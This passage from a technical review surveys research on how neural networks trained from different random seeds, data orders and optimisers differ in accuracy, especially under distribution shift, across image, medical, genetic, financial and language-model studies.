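| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The finite size of the test set cannot explain a spread of 2.4 points. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The ObjectNet spread is much smaller, but D'Amour and colleagues found that it also exceeded what randomly distributed errors would produce, whereas the spread on the ordinary ImageNet images did not.

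Jordan confirmed the pattern with 1,000 networks. With test-set noise removed, the standard deviation across networks was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on a second test set collected to resemble it, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings. Two other shifted test sets also had at least six times the variance of the second ImageNet set.

Jordan does not determine the reason. In the random feature model, only shifts along particular directions make models trained from different seeds disagree. The table's mix of large and small spreads is consistent with this, but neither set of experiments tested whether the corruptions shift the data along such directions.

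The medical experiments of D'Amour and colleagues are closer to real deployment but smaller. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random initialisation before fine-tuning. Performance varied more between networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of such images did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Its accuracy varied significantly between seeds for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), and one such result could easily occur by chance when testing four groups.

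For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model with 20 more seeds. On a task of identifying which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how strongly each model's tendency to favor "he" or "she" correlated with the actual share of women in an occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning did not erase differences that arose during pretraining.

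### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

These results seem to conflict with the pattern mentioned earlier, that CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this pattern, noting that larger models and data sets improve both kinds of accuracy together. In the table above, BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row.

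However, this regularity describes differences between training procedures, and models that differ only in their random seed deviate from it. From ResNet-50 to BiT, accuracy rises by 10.3 points on ImageNet and by 35.8 on pixelated images, or about 3.5 points for each point on ImageNet. At that rate, a spread of 0.11 points between ResNet-50 seeds on ImageNet would correspond to 0.4 points on pixelated images, but the actual spread is six times as large.

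Within each group of networks, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which seeds would do well under the corruptions, and none of the correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation (1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. In the language experiments, models that were better at judging whether one sentence follows from another also tended to handle spelling errors better, with correlations of about 0.4. On most other stress tests, the correlation was close to zero.

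Jordan's result helps explain the weak correlations. If nearly all the variation in measured accuracy between seeds comes from the finite test set, that variation cannot predict performance on other data. Accuracy may therefore still be relevant to robustness despite the low correlations, which show that seeds of the same network differ so little in real accuracy that choosing the best one on held-out data achieves almost nothing.

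The same thing can happen without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues studied polygenic scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group them into highly correlated clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different random choice of variant from every cluster, and fitted them to data from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

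The 1,000 predictors were about equally accurate for other British participants, but differed much more in accuracy for non-British participants. The rank correlation between their accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

This resembles the two-weight example, where the data could not determine how to divide the weight between x₁ and x₂. Two variants that nearly coincide in one population may coincide less often in another, and the choice between them then affects the prediction. Here the arbitrary choice is which inputs to use, and no random training seed is involved.

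### Does width remove the differences?

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022), Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues measured how much training data it takes before a network's finite width begins to matter. They trained three-layer rectifier networks, most with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, to learn polynomials, and combined 20 seeds with 20 training sets in each setting. They subtracted each network's initial function from its output so that random starting outputs could not cause disagreement between networks.

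With few examples, networks close to the neural tangent regime were about as accurate as the infinitely wide kernel predictor. They became less accurate than the kernel predictor once the number of examples reached a threshold proportional to √N, far below the number of neurons. Averaging over 20 seeds removed much of the gap, so much of the extra error was specific to the seed.

The √N arises because the kernel predictor's error in this task falls like 1/n², while finite width adds an error of order 1/N, and the two are equal when n is of order √N. In the random feature example too, more data reduced the kernel risk faster than the disagreement, so S/R rose. Even when a network has many more neurons than training examples, much of its error can therefore come from its seed if the task is easy enough that little other error remains.

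Feature learning delayed this transition. When Atanasov and colleagues scaled down the network's output, which makes the features change more during training, a smaller fraction of the error came from the seed. But with enough data, the seed became the main source of error in these networks too. Wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR showed the same qualitative pattern.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared networks of different widths under the scaling that preserves feature learning at infinite width. Most of the networks were trained on little or no repeated data. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks with just 128 channels per layer had nearly the same losses as much wider ones throughout training, and nearly the same outputs on individual test images.

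Harder tasks required more width. On ImageNet, about 512 channels were nearly enough for four passes through the data. A language model trained on Wikipedia articles needed a width of about 4,000. Below these widths, networks behaved similarly early in training but differed later, with the narrowest falling behind first.

Vyas and colleagues separate two sources of error in narrow networks. The variance between seeds shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as in the random feature model, and averaging networks removes it. But narrow networks also make errors that averaging does not remove, and on the harder tasks these were much larger. This clearly departs from the random feature model, where the average of many networks with N > n matches an infinitely wide one. An average of narrow trained networks did worse than a single wide one, so the average itself changes with width.

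The agreement also weakened when the networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images. Neither kind of error reached zero on the training set at the largest widths tested, though both approached zero on test images from the same distribution. These comparisons did not include shifted data, so they don't show whether wide networks that agree on ordinary images also agree on pixelated ones.

In practical networks, size seems to affect agreement between copies mainly through accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of one medical image classifier, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On two of the five data sets, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of cases on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three, neither accuracy nor that share changed by more than 0.7 points. The larger networks differed from the smaller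 ones in more than width, so this comparison does not test the 1/N law.

### How close are trained networks to their kernels?

If a trained network stays in the neural tangent regime, its kernel at the start of training should predict its performance. In Atanasov and colleagues' experiments, the initial kernel did predict performance when the output scale was large. At small scales, the features changed and the initial kernel no longer matched the networks' performance. Kernel regression with the kernel computed from the final weights reproduced the networks' test error at every width and output scale compared.

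The match with the final kernel is of limited use for prediction, because that kernel depends on the labels and the seed, and computing it requires training the network. The match does suggest how the earlier analysis might extend to feature learning. Networks trained from different seeds would still differ because their kernels are random, but training would have shaped those kernels to fit the task.

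According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), linear approximations of ordinary networks trained from scratch miss their feature learning and often overstate how much data the networks need, but language models seem to stay nearly linear during fine-tuning.

It is less certain how closely finite deep networks match this behavior. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the initial and later kernel matrices. But a few large eigenvalues can dominate this measure. Suppose two matrices share an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100, and each also has ten eigenvalues of 1 in directions that do not overlap with the other's. Their cosine similarity is 0.999, although they differ completely outside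 the shared direction. In the random feature model, the small eigenvalues were the ones that made seeds disagree.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared the outputs directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and measured how far its predictions were from those of its linear approximation. A penalty of strength λ pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values. The results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews were:

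| Penalty λ | Divergence from the linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For scale, it is about 0.54 between a prediction that gives one of two classes a probability of 99% and another that gives it 55%. So without a penalty, the linear approximation was rough on this task. It was better on a grammar task, where the divergence was 0.21.

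Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning isn't automatically linear, but that a moderate penalty can make it more nearly linear with little loss of accuracy. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check of near-linear training on LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. It also notes that earlier results on kernel behaviour in fine-tuning depend on the prompts and the scale of training.

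Where the approximation holds, LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, is a random feature model. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. Normally A starts random and B starts at zero, so the network's initial output matches the pretrained model's for every seed. Because B is zero, a small change in A has no effect at first. The derivative with respect to B is GAᵀ, where G is the derivative with respect to the frozen matrix. The features are therefore random projections of the pretrained network's gradient, and the seed determines the projection. The number of rows in A corresponds to the width and is typically small (8 in the RoBERTa experiments).

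This would make runs with different seeds disagree even though they share a pretrained model and an initial function. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the total effect of the seed in LoRA fine-tuning. The seed set both A and the order of the data, so the experiment does not separate their effects. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usually quoted sampling error of ±3.4 points. That error covers only the choice of questions, so someone relying on it to compare models can mistake a change of seed for an improvement.

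### How much do language models vary?

Repeating pretraining takes much more compute than repeating fine-tuning, so studies that repeat it use smaller models or fewer seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the largest sets of repeated runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

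Models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs of the largest model whose training loss had spiked. Individual answers were much less similar. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. If the four options are chosen equally often, two models with this κ give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

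Agreement had peaked earlier, at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had only begun to do better than chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to each next word. After a brief initial phase, models with different seeds rapidly became more alike, then rapidly diverged, and finally began to converge again slowly.

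Language models may agree early in training because they have all learned little more than which words are common. Similarly, very small networks in the random feature model agree because their outputs are all close to zero. The language models' later convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest ones. They also agreed more reliably on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution.

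Larger models still vary on particular tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks differed greatly between seeds, while average next-word prediction quality was relatively stable. The differences in accuracy remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

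*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on models with three billion weights, using three seeds for each method. The standard model's score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points across seeds. The new method's apparent benefit ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone using only one seed could have concluded either that the method helps or that it hurts. On groups of other tasks, the effect had the same direction for all three seeds.

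Fine-tuning adds variation in behaviour that its training data do not directly address. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models after fine-tuning with three random seeds. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied somewhat less. Averaging over the seeds gave a more reliable measure of a model's biases. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, and bias tests may be noisier than knowledge tests. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that their own measurements of gender bias, which also varied a lot, were noisy.

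*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models retained recognisable fingerprints of their seed after training. These fingerprints need not affect anything a user would notice.

### Seed, data order and optimiser

The order of the examples has no effect on the final fit of a random feature model, but in deep networks it matters about as much as the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted separately, their variances would add up, and changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, but the result fits earlier evidence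 that either source alone produces most of the variation.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in one initial weight of an image classifier. The resulting networks differed as much as networks trained from different seeds. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, although it depended on the length of training. Summers and Dinneen also found that longer training does not remove the variation, since performance varied about as much after 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 as after 50.

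With a positive penalty, a random feature model's fit is a smooth function of W, so a tiny change in W produces only a tiny change in the predictions. Deep networks amplify small differences during training, as the chains of three weights did in the earlier example, but far more strongly. Older studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order mattered more. If any small disturbance can produce nearly the full variation, we can't measure how much of it one source causes by holding that source fixed.

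The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, has a different kind of effect. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast the volatility of US stocks with four network designs and three optimisers. To separate the optimiser's effect from the seed's, they trained networks with different optimisers from the same initial weights and on data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of two such networks were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs with one optimiser. In the other comparison, between two optimisers on a transformer, the design behind most language models, the two distances were the same.

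The networks' typical errors differed by less than 0.7%, while the differences between their predictions were 5% to 17% as large as a typical error. Squaring the latter range gives a ratio S/R of 0.003 to 0.03, far below the values in the random feature examples. Most of the error is unpredictable market noise, which increases R without affecting S. Even so, when Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose stocks, portfolios with similar returns for their risk differed by up to 58% in how much trading they required.

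Each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate and weight penalty, so the comparison is between whole training configurations. As with the choice of kernel in the neural tangent regime, retraining with new seeds would not reveal the effect of the choice of configuration.
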